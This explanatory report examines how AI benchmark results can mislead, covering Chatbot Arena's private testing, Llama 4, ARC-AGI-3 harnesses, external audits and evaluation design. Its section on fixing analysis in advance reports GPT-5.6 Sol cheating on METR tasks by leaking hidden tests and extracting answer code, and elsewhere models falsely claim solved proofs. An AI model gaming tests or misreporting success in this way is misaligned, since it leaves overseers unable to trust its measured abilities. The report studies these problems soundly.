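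To estimate how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate against a small Llama model was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the scores were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the extra skill was fairly specific to the kind of question that Arena's users ask. In addition, 7.3% of the Arena prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

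The leaderboard also stopped showing many models without telling their providers. Its code listed 47 as retired, but the researchers found 205 that had almost stopped appearing. Retiring models can distort a ranking when users' questions change. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and the score of a model retired early would not reflect how well it handled them. Open-weight models were retired slightly more often than proprietary ones (87.8% compared with 80%), but this difference is much smaller than the differences in exposure.

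### Who wrote the study

Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere or its research arm. Cohere competes with the companies the study criticises, and its models appear on the same leaderboard. The study began after the researchers noticed that one of their own models was getting few battles. Another author worked at the Allen Institute for AI, which the paper presents as having got too little exposure. The rest came from universities, including Princeton, Stanford and MIT.

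*The Leaderboard Illusion* discloses Cohere's submissions and explains how they led to the study. These ties don't make the findings wrong, and Cohere's access to the site made some of the experiments possible. But the training experiment used Cohere's private data and an unreleased base model, so outsiders cannot repeat it exactly. The paper later appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, so reviewers outside the dispute had examined it.

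### The leaderboard's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* accepted some of the recommendations but disputed six claims.

| Subject | Singh and colleagues | LMArena |
|---|---|---|
| Open models | Fully open-source models got 8.9% of the data | Open models of all kinds make up 40.9% |
| Gain from testing many variants | About 50 points from 20 variants, or about 100 from 10 | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, then falling to zero |
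| Identical copies | Their scores differed by 17 points | The margins of error overlap |
| Who could test privately | A few preferred providers | Any provider, if the site had capacity |
| The policy on private tests | Unstated | Public since March 1, 2024 |
| Training on Arena data | Raised the win rate on ArenaHard by 112% | ArenaHard has no human voters and is not the Arena |

The argument over open models is mostly about how to label them. LMArena complained that the researchers had left out open-weight models such as Llama. The paper reports those separately, and its two figures add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's total.

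LMArena has the better estimate of how much testing many variants raises a score. It objected that the researchers had simulated the effect with an arbitrary spread of scores. Their paper gives two inconsistent results, about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text and about 100 from 10 in a summary. If scores are normally distributed, a gain of 100 points from 10 variants would require a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than the real submissions appear to have. LMArena's estimate of 11 points from 50 tests corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5. But that estimate is still above zero, so both sides agree that picking the best variant inflates a new score.

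LMArena also argued that helping companies find their best model is good, and that any substantial gain has to come from a better model. This is true of the real part of the gain, but it doesn't justify publishing a winner's score without a warning that it is partly luck.

The two sides disagree more about fairness. LMArena says that large labs test more models because they build more, and that Cohere itself had nine pre-release models tested in early 2025, more than xAI or OpenAI. That weakens the claim of favouritism, although Singh and colleagues say Cohere ran its private tests as experiments for the study. LMArena also said it deliberately showed the best models more often because users preferred them. That is a sensible way to run a popular website, but it gives the leading companies more data.

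LMArena has since changed its rules. Its September 2025 policy explicitly lets every provider test several variants, provides for a public list of retired models, and marks a score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release (LMArena, 2025). The organisation later renamed itself Arena. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), says that the site typically shows public models at equal rates, with some adjustments, such as showing new and leading models more often.

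Singh and colleagues had also asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a fixed limit on private variants, perhaps three at a time. Arena's latest policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, contains neither. Companies can still test models and see the results in private, and they can withdraw an unreleased model during testing. Arena now warns readers that a new score may fall, but they still cannot see how many variants the company tried.

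### Llama 4

A company can also publish a score for one model and release another. Willison pointed out that the Llama 4 model ranked on the Arena was not the one Meta released. The score may have accurately measured how much voters liked the version they saw, but it was poor evidence about the version people could download.

Meta's other Llama 4 results also attracted suspicion. When outsiders had trouble reproducing them, Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle blamed differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. But Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times as he left the company that the results were "fudged a little bit", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to improve its scores, and that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg,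 "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved".

LeCun was not a neutral witness, because he was leaving to found his own start-up and was highly critical of Meta's AI operation, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports. But he was a senior insider, and his account fits what outsiders had already found on the Arena.

If he is right, each Llama 4 score could be genuine while the table as a whole described a model that didn't exist. A model tuned for conversation might do well with voters and badly at mathematics, and another might do the reverse. Combining their best scores under one name suggests that a single model can do both. This is honest if the company tells readers which version produced each score. If it presents the scores as one model's, it goes beyond selective reporting and makes a false claim, even though every number is true.

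Arena now requires a company that launches a model early on its site to confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

### Which harness, and how much computation

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the harness can affect a score. The benchmark puts a model in unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and goals as it plays (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% on its Standard harness and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter.

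The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models. It lets a model write notes and select which ones to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own memory system, which preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work instead of reconstructing it from notes.

Extra computation doesn't explain the difference. According to ARC Prize, the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while the one that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored on the Standard harness at maximum effort.

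The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because all the models were tested under the same conditions. The 99.9% score measures Astra together with OpenAI's memory features, which is what customers who use those features want to know. It also shows that the model could handle nearly all the games with those features. For a dangerous skill, the higher score would matter more, since an attacker will use whatever software works best.

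OpenAI had argued for its own settings before Astra's release. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI described being puzzled by the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The scores tripled when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. In one game, Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness, while no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

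This is a reasonable complaint, because a harness that discards a model's reasoning handicaps the model in a way customers can avoid. But OpenAI looked for the problem because the score was disappointing, and corrections prompted by disappointing scores will tend to push scores up.

On other benchmarks, more computation can raise a score considerably. A model that solves a certain kind of programming task 30% of the time would score 83% if it got five independent attempts and needed only one success. That figure is useful to a programmer who can run the code and see which attempt works, but it would mislead a patient asking a medical question, who has no easy way to tell the right answer from the wrong ones.

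### Which rivals to compare with

An accurate score can still mislead when it is compared with a score from a different setup. After Astra's launch, many people compared its 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW notes that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, and admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison without a caveat. Astra scored about eight times as much as Sol on the Standard harness, but almost 13 times as much in the mismatched comparison. The improvement was very large either way, but people who relied on the mismatched figures credited the model with a gain that came from the software around it.

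Comparisons between companies create more ways for accurate scores to mislead. When a rival has not published a score on a benchmark, a developer has to leave the rival out or test the rival's model itself. If it runs the test, it chooses the harness and computing budget for both models, and its staff know their own model much better. Even with equal effort, they could bring out less of what the rival's model can do. Developers presumably face this choice often, since Baack and colleagues found few benchmarks in common use.

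### Training for the type of test

A developer can also raise its model's score without contamination, by training the model for the type of task in the test rather than on the test questions themselves. A company that expects mathematics questions in English can train its model heavily on mathematics in English. The model does get better at those questions, so the higher score is accurate. It misleads only if readers take it as a sign of general ability.

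*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, describes this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. (Its co-author Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford also worked on *The Leaderboard Illusion*.) The evaluator wants a model that does well on every task that matters to society, but knows only some of those tasks. The developer wants the highest published score. The developer may know of important tasks that the evaluator has missed, because developers build their own private tests and sometimes pay for outside ones, as OpenAI did with the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

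If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer gains nothing by improving at anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed set can guarantee the best outcome when some tasks are missing from it. They do this by supposing that a missing task is important enough to change which model is best. Any fixed test can therefore fail in this way, but the proof doesn't show that every one does.

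Their solution is to keep the tasks secret and draw one at random. The developer then has to prepare for every task it thinks might come up, including some the evaluator doesn't have. If the developer's expectations match society's needs, the model it builds is also the best one for society. Otherwise, the loss is at most 4*B* times the distance between those expectations and needs, where *B* is the largest difference that changing the model can make to the score on a single task. The distance runs from 0, for a perfect match, to 1, for no overlap. Since the loss can never exceed *B*, the formula is informative only when the distance is below a quarter. A developer with badly mistaken expectations could still build a narrow model.

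One random task gives a very noisy score, so an evaluator would want to use more. Using *k* tasks divides the variance of the score by roughly *k* but reveals more of the test each round. If there are *N* possible tasks, the limit on the loss after *t* rounds is 4*B* × *kt*/(*kt* + *N*). With 400 possible tasks and eight per round, this limit reaches *B*, and so stops being informative, after about 17 rounds, or four months of weekly leaderboard updates.

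The evaluator can recover by finding out which tasks its test has missed, for example from users' complaints, and adding them. Truong and colleagues simulated this with data from 48 AI models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions. They reduced the questions to eight underlying skills and gave the evaluator tasks that covered only four. Over 200 rounds, the harm from leaks kept growing if the evaluator never changed its tasks, but peaked and then fell if it corrected them regularly. The results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and rarely updated them, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks work by default.

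The simulation used real scores but an imaginary developer, which always trains in whatever way it expects will score best. Real companies also care about customers who need skills that no benchmark covers, and they can't redirect a training run every week. The Cohere experiment is better evidence that training can be this specific, although it involved one small model. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private tests are harder for outsiders to check. FutureHouse could find the wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam only because it could read the questions.

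## What have outside evaluators found that developers had not reported?

Outside evaluators can investigate questions that a company would rather avoid. They can ignore the release date, compare rival products, recruit experts from other fields and publish bad results. A company could do most of this too, but its staff have less reason to, and they need permission to publish. The main disadvantage for outsiders is that they usually have to wait until the product is on sale. For example, *The Leaderboard Illusion* exposed private testing on Chatbot Arena only after companies had been advertising their ranks for months.

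### Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals faced this problem before frontier models existed. Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, offered them a statistical model that warned staff when a patient seemed likely to develop sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs and is less deadly when treated early. Fierce Healthcare reported that 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, used the model.

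Epic had developed and checked the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic claimed in its information sheet that the model could distinguish a patient with sepsis from one without it at least 76% of the time, Healthcare Innovation reports. This measure, called the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model 1.

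*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the claim at Michigan Medicine, an academic health system. The study compared the model's predictions with the outcomes of 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. A later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, reports that the model caught only 33% of the sepsis cases and that only 12% of its warnings were correct. In 1,000 hospitalisations, the model would therefore catch about 23 cases of sepsis, miss about 47 and raise about 170 false alarms.

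Epic and the research team defined sepsis differently, according to a team member quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, so Epic had not necessarily miscalculated. Epic relied on billing codes, which the team considered too imprecise to be useful to patients or hospitals.

The Michigan result also came from a single health system. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the same model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, which is in line with Epic's claim.

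Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version learns from each hospital's own data and uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Both changes address weaknesses that outsiders had found, although Epic may have had other reasons. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the new version on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The model still raised many false alarms, and its performance varied a lot between hospitals.

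### Proof or bluff

In early 2025, the best AI models matched or beat top human contestants on the AIME mathematics problems. An AIME answer is just a number, so a model can get full marks with faulty reasoning. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) instead asked models for complete proofs for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They began within hours of the problems' release, so the first models they tested could not have seen the answers in training.

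Each model attempted every problem four times. Two graders marked each proof out of 7, drawn from a group of four who had all been on their national olympiad teams or reached the last stage of selection. Seven of the 11 models eventually tested averaged 2 points or fewer out of 42, and only one of their 168 solutions got full marks. One of the seven, OpenAI's o1-pro, averaged 1.2 points, and its attempts cost $228. The models nearly always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed.

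The graders also noticed that many models put a final answer in a box even when the problem asked only for a proof, a habit that AIME scores would not have shown. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards answers a computer can easily find and check. On one problem, the model QwQ worked out that every even number was a solution but boxed only 2.

The researchers also tried using AI models as graders. OpenAI's o3-mini inflated scores by a factor of up to 22. OpenAI's o4-mini came much closer to the human marks but gave solutions from OpenAI's models 41.3% more points than their quality justified. By contrast, o3-mini slightly favoured other companies' models. Still, a developer that uses its own model as a judge could unintentionally give its products an advantage.

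These results went out of date quickly. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 2.0, but a version released in May 2025 scored 12.6, the best result in the study. Part of that gain is doubtful, because by then the problems were public and the graders knew which model they were marking. A later improvement was harder to dispute. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites a July announcement by Google DeepMind that an advanced version of Gemini had officially reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Petrov and colleagues' description of models as "still far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning" was fair for most models in March, but wrong about the best one four months later.

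### ChatGPT Health

On January 7, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions. The company said it could help advise people how urgently to see a clinician, but that it "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026).

Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai began testing ChatGPT Health two days later. They published the results in Nature Medicine on February 23 as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the study the product's first independent safety evaluation.

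The team wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added data such as test results. They ran each of these 60 cases under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 answers. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24–48 hours, or going to an emergency department immediately. Three physicians had separately decided the correct level of care for each case. Mount Sinai calls them independent, but their initials match those of three of the study's authors.

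The study made the news for finding that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. Its *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' comments and the researchers' replies, shows that this figure came from only four clear emergencies, all involving either asthma attacks or diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). The researchers ran each case under 16 conditions, and 33 of the 64 answers were not urgent enough. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers tested four more.

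| Emergency | Answers | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 32 | 28 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 128 | 0 |

The headline figure would have been 17% if it had included the extra emergencies. Neither number measures how often the product misses emergencies in real life, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose. The same reviewer pointed out that changing details such as the patient's race had made little difference, so the 960 tests were not really separate.

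The researchers argued that the true error rate was probably higher than 52%, because real patients describe their symptoms less clearly. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the wording and answer format affected the result by giving the same 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself because it wasn't available in Australia, where they work.

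| Format of the four emergency cases | Answers scored as not urgent enough |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, with a choice of four letters | 17% |
| Original wording, with a free answer | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words, with a choice of four letters | 21% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words, with a free answer | 50% |

None of the low-scoring free-text answers to the rewritten cases told the patient to stay at home. The models typically advised seeing a doctor the same day, and going to an emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. The graders, also AI models, had to match this advice to one of four lettered options and chose "within 24–48 hours". A physician who checked two of these answers considered both safe.

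This shows that 50% can be an artefact of scoring, but it doesn't explain ChatGPT Health's own errors, because ChatGPT Health had to choose a letter. On the asthma case that included test results, all six models chose the emergency department every time with the original prompt, while ChatGPT Health did not. The correct answer is also in some doubt, because the physician who helped to check the Australian study didn't agree that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to an emergency department immediately.

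In an earlier version of their paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues concluded that the format, rather than the models' ability, caused the failures. When they repeated the test with the original cases, free answers to the rewritten questions scored slightly worse overall than the original format (78.7% compared with 81.8%), so they narrowed the claim and changed the title.

The scoring dispute doesn't affect the Mount Sinai team's results on suicide, since the researchers only had to record whether ChatGPT Health showed a banner with a crisis helpline, as it was supposed to do for people at risk. They first noticed a problem in one scenario, where the banner appeared in all 16 conversations without test results but in none of the 16 that included normal results. A reviewer asked for more evidence, so they expanded the test to seven scenarios, each in two versions, and the banner appeared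 in only four of the 14 cases. It appeared more reliably for one patient with no method of suicide in mind than for patients who had thought of one.

OpenAI told Pulse, a publication for British doctors, that it welcomed independent research and was continuously updating the model, but that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the product. eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?* reports that the company had designed the product for conversations with follow-up questions and was still limiting access while it worked on safety. The Australian results support the point about follow-up questions, because 60% of the free answers depended on something the patient would have to check or report. That point is a weaker defence of the missing banners, because someone in a crisis may send only one message.

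In June, OpenAI said the free version of ChatGPT now performed about as well as its best models on the company's own health evaluations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). It launched health features for US users on July 23 (OpenAI, 2026, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*). The Mount Sinai team plans to test updated versions. Until it publishes those results, OpenAI's claim of improvement rests on tests OpenAI designed.

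### Agents that do research

AI companies increasingly claim that their models help build the next ones. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this. They wanted to know whether an AI agent, a system that works through a long task by itself, could answer an open research question in addition to improving a score.

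In what they call a "shadow evaluation", Kirgis and colleagues took the main questions from two papers that other researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public. An agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model credits, further credits for experiments and full internet access to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't find the answers online, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

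The agent did all the engineering without human help, but the graders rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. It proposed ideas similar to the human researchers' but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. It spent less than half of its model credits on each paper. AI reviewers criticised its drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats to its findings when it should have designed better experiments.

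The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this and have released the reviews for others to judge. Submitting the papers anonymously to a conference could have hidden that an AI wrote them, but acceptance depends partly on chance. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated. A company could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that were accepted.

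Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at research. But the researchers repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same problems, so the choice of model or harness probably doesn't explain the result.

The study is compatible with OpenAI's claim, because a model can save researchers weeks of work on a training job and still be unable to write a good paper. It is better evidence against the idea that companies could already hand whole research projects to their agents. The olympiad study showed how quickly a negative result can become outdated, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers.

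### Checking the developers' own reports

Outsiders can also examine the argument in a developer's report without rerunning its tests. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report with a section arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed this section using some unpublished material from Anthropic.

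METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in an internal survey as a negative one. The survey was about how people used the model, so a negative answer presumably made the model look less capable. METR also thought the survey was too small, with poorly framed questions and too few answer choices. Anthropic's argument had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research.

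METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk, but it probably would have disagreed based on the report alone. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and it published its review of the original alongside an updated review, so readers can see what was wrong the first time.

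Some gaps are visible to anyone who reads the developers' reports carefully. In 2025, OpenAI warned that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, but concluded that they couldn't yet. Its o3 model had matched or beaten human experts on three of the four biology tests in the report, and OpenAI didn't explain what result would have changed its conclusion. Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro's knowledge of dangerous science, but no human scores for comparison. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 had done better than an older model on three simulated hacking exercises, two of which the older model had already passed, but didn't say how much better.

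Comparisons with outside results also suggest that companies sometimes put too little work into elicitation. On the same group of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from its Sonnet 3.6 model, while METR had got 0.51. Google DeepMind raised a model's score on its own research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's model still wasn't capable of dangerous hacking, but the company's tests could not have established that.

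### Why the developers hadn't reported these things

Only the missing survey answer looks like a simple oversight. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material to examine, which it probably would not have done if it were trying to hide a counting error.

Lack of expertise explains these failures less than we might expect. OpenAI had 262 physicians help with HealthBench, its medical test, and emergency referral is one of that test's main themes. The company could easily have written 14 cases about suicidal thoughts and checked whether the banner appeared. We can't tell from the public evidence whether nobody did this, or somebody did and OpenAI launched the product anyway. Epic had a large dataset, and its problem was a definition based on billing codes. Those codes are easy to collect, so convenience may have mattered more than ignorance.

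Convenience probably explains the olympiad case too, because a computer can mark an AIME answer instantly, while a proof needs an expert reader. But Google DeepMind did announce a result on olympiad proofs once it had a gold-medal score. That could be selective reporting, or companies may just wait until they are ready before entering competitions.

The information companies keep private is better evidence of reluctance. Wong and colleagues complained that vendors of medical models relied on confidential performance documents that no independent expert had reviewed. A company that doesn't say which test result would count as dangerous also cannot fail its own test later. Explaining which result would count would take a few paragraphs, so a lack of skill or time is an unlikely reason when several companies leave it out. They may be reluctant to commit themselves, although each could also be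 copying the format of the others' reports.

A developer could have run the tests that Kirgis and colleagues ran more easily. OpenAI and Anthropic have plenty of unpublished research, staff who already know the answers and cheap access to their own models. They may have run such tests privately, but if they did, they had little commercial reason to publish a rejection.

### Cases picked for their failures

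We can't estimate from these cases how often developers' claims are wrong, because this section covers only cases where outsiders found a problem. Suppose researchers check 100 claims and 10 turn out to be wrong. If they publish eight of those failures but only 18 of the 90 confirmations, 31% of the published studies will report a failure, about three times the true rate. Anyone who then looks for striking examples will find mostly failures. Researchers also tend to check claims that already look suspicious.

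The same studies also contain much reassuring evidence. ChatGPT Health recognised every textbook emergency, and 96% of its answers on borderline cases fell within the range physicians considered acceptable. The researchers found no statistically significant effect of race or gender, though they had too few errors to rule out an important racial difference. Epic's second model did well in four health systems, and METR endorsed Anthropic's conclusion.

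Outsiders also have a reason to prefer dramatic results, which get more attention from journals and reporters. Ramaswamy and colleagues called their first draft "The jagged edge of ChatGPT Health", with a subtitle about AI products for consumers in general. After a reviewer objected that they had tested only one product, they published under a more modest title. But the 52% figure stayed in the abstract, and many news reports repeated it without mentioning that it came from two conditions.

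One well-documented case can refute a specific claim, such as that Epic's model would reach an AUC of 0.76 at every hospital that used it. To estimate how often developers are wrong, researchers would have to list developers' claims in advance, test a random sample and publish every result, including unremarkable ones.

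## How is a fair evaluation designed?

A test is unfair to a developer if it marks correct answers wrong or runs the model in poor software. It is unfair to rival companies if it gives one model more help than the others. It can also be unfair to the people who rely on the result, such as customers, regulators and anyone a dangerous model could hurt, if the score measures something other than what they care about. These people's interests should come first, because they usually can't check the result, while a developer can publish a rebuttal.

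Much of the procedure consists of making choices before the results arrive, when nobody knows whom those choices will favour.

### State the claim

The right set-up for a test depends on what the evaluator wants to show. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends a different set-up for each of three claims.

| Claim | Suitable set-up |
|---|---|
| The model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would have |
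| One model is better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen beforehand |
| The safeguards stop attackers | The strongest attack that a realistic attacker could mount within a set budget |

Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show the difference, since only the lower one supports a comparison with other companies' models.

The table leaves out claims about how well a product works for ordinary users. A test of medical advice for the public should use the app as patients find it, because they will use it without a custom harness. Some tests of danger also need an unskilled user. For testing whether a model could help an inexperienced criminal, the British AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests prompts that reflect this inexperience, perhaps copied from real beginners' conversations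 with AI systems.

### Choose tasks that represent it

A benchmark may cover only the part of a skill that is easy to mark. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, requires answers that a computer can check, such as a whole number. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that such problems usually require quite different skills from writing proofs, which would explain the results of the olympiad study. Epoch AI asks its reviewers to check that a model can't solve the problems through shortcuts or pattern matching. This makes a high score better evidence of mathematical understanding, but it still isn't evidence that the model can write proofs.

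The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define precisely the skill they are testing, state which parts of it the test leaves out, and measure its components separately. It also warns that deciding to automate marking can push evaluators towards testing whatever a machine can mark.

Gaps in a test matter most when the result is reassuring, because a high score in one area can be enough to show a danger. The AI Security Institute found that performance varies greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area doesn't show that a model would be little use to an attacker.

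### Fix the analysis in advance

Preregistration means settling the method before collecting any data. In the International Network's strict version, evaluators write, review and approve the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start setting up the model. The plan should specify the number of runs, the main score, the result that would refute the claim, and how to handle refusals, crashes and cheating.

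How an evaluation counts cheating can determine its result. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. On its software tasks, METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its interim submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

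| How METR counted the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours. Without such a rule, somebody could have used the same runs to publish 270 hours to alarm people or 11 hours to reassure them.

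The rule doesn't make 11.3 correct, however. A model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so treating the run as a failure may understate its ability. Leaving these runs out removes all the data on several long tasks, and METR has few of those. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. Counting cheating as success measures a different skill, although an evaluator worried about hacking might want to measure it.

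METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models, basing this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. GPT-5.4 had the same problem. OpenAI notes in its guidance that METR's estimate for that model fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers disqualified successes that came from cheating.

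### Keep some tasks secret

Keeping a test secret protects it from contamination. Contamination spoiled SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems that OpenAI released in 2024. Each problem comes from the public history of an open-source project, and the model has to fix a bug without seeing the tests that check its code.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5 questioned three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the benchmark. All three could recall details of some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a problem's description and the exact fix when given only the problem's identification number, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 could see the correct fixes while it asked the questions, so OpenAI used another model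 to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

Secret tasks reduce this problem but are harder to check. Epoch AI keeps most of FrontierMath private and has published 12 of its 338 problems as examples. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, has exclusive access to part of it. Even if OpenAI never trains on those problems, its rivals have good reason to object to this access.

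A reasonable compromise is to publish a sample of the tasks, keep the rest secret for scoring, and release old tasks once new ones replace them. Specialists with no stake in the result could check the secret tasks under a confidentiality agreement.

### Give each model comparable help

Running every model in the same harness seems the obvious way to compare them. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a team led by Princeton researchers (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models this way on nine benchmarks of web browsing, programming, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or roughly $2 each. The team's software spread them over hundreds of virtual machines, which cut the testing time from weeks to hours. Philanthropic funders and Princeton paid for the project, and OpenAI provided credits for testing its models.

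Earlier results were of little use for comparing models. Kapoor and colleagues found that only two of the nine benchmarks had results for at least four of these models tested with the same harness.

Results on one web-browsing benchmark suggest that no harness is neutral. Anthropic's models did better in a harness called BrowserUse, while OpenAI's did better in one called SeeAct, so an evaluator who chose either would have favoured one company without meaning to. The choice also affects cost. Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse cost $1,577 and GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

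A bigger budget doesn't always produce a better score. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting left a model's accuracy the same or lowered it. Limited funds can still exclude a model from a test. The researchers didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on the web-browsing benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half as much as all their other runs combined.

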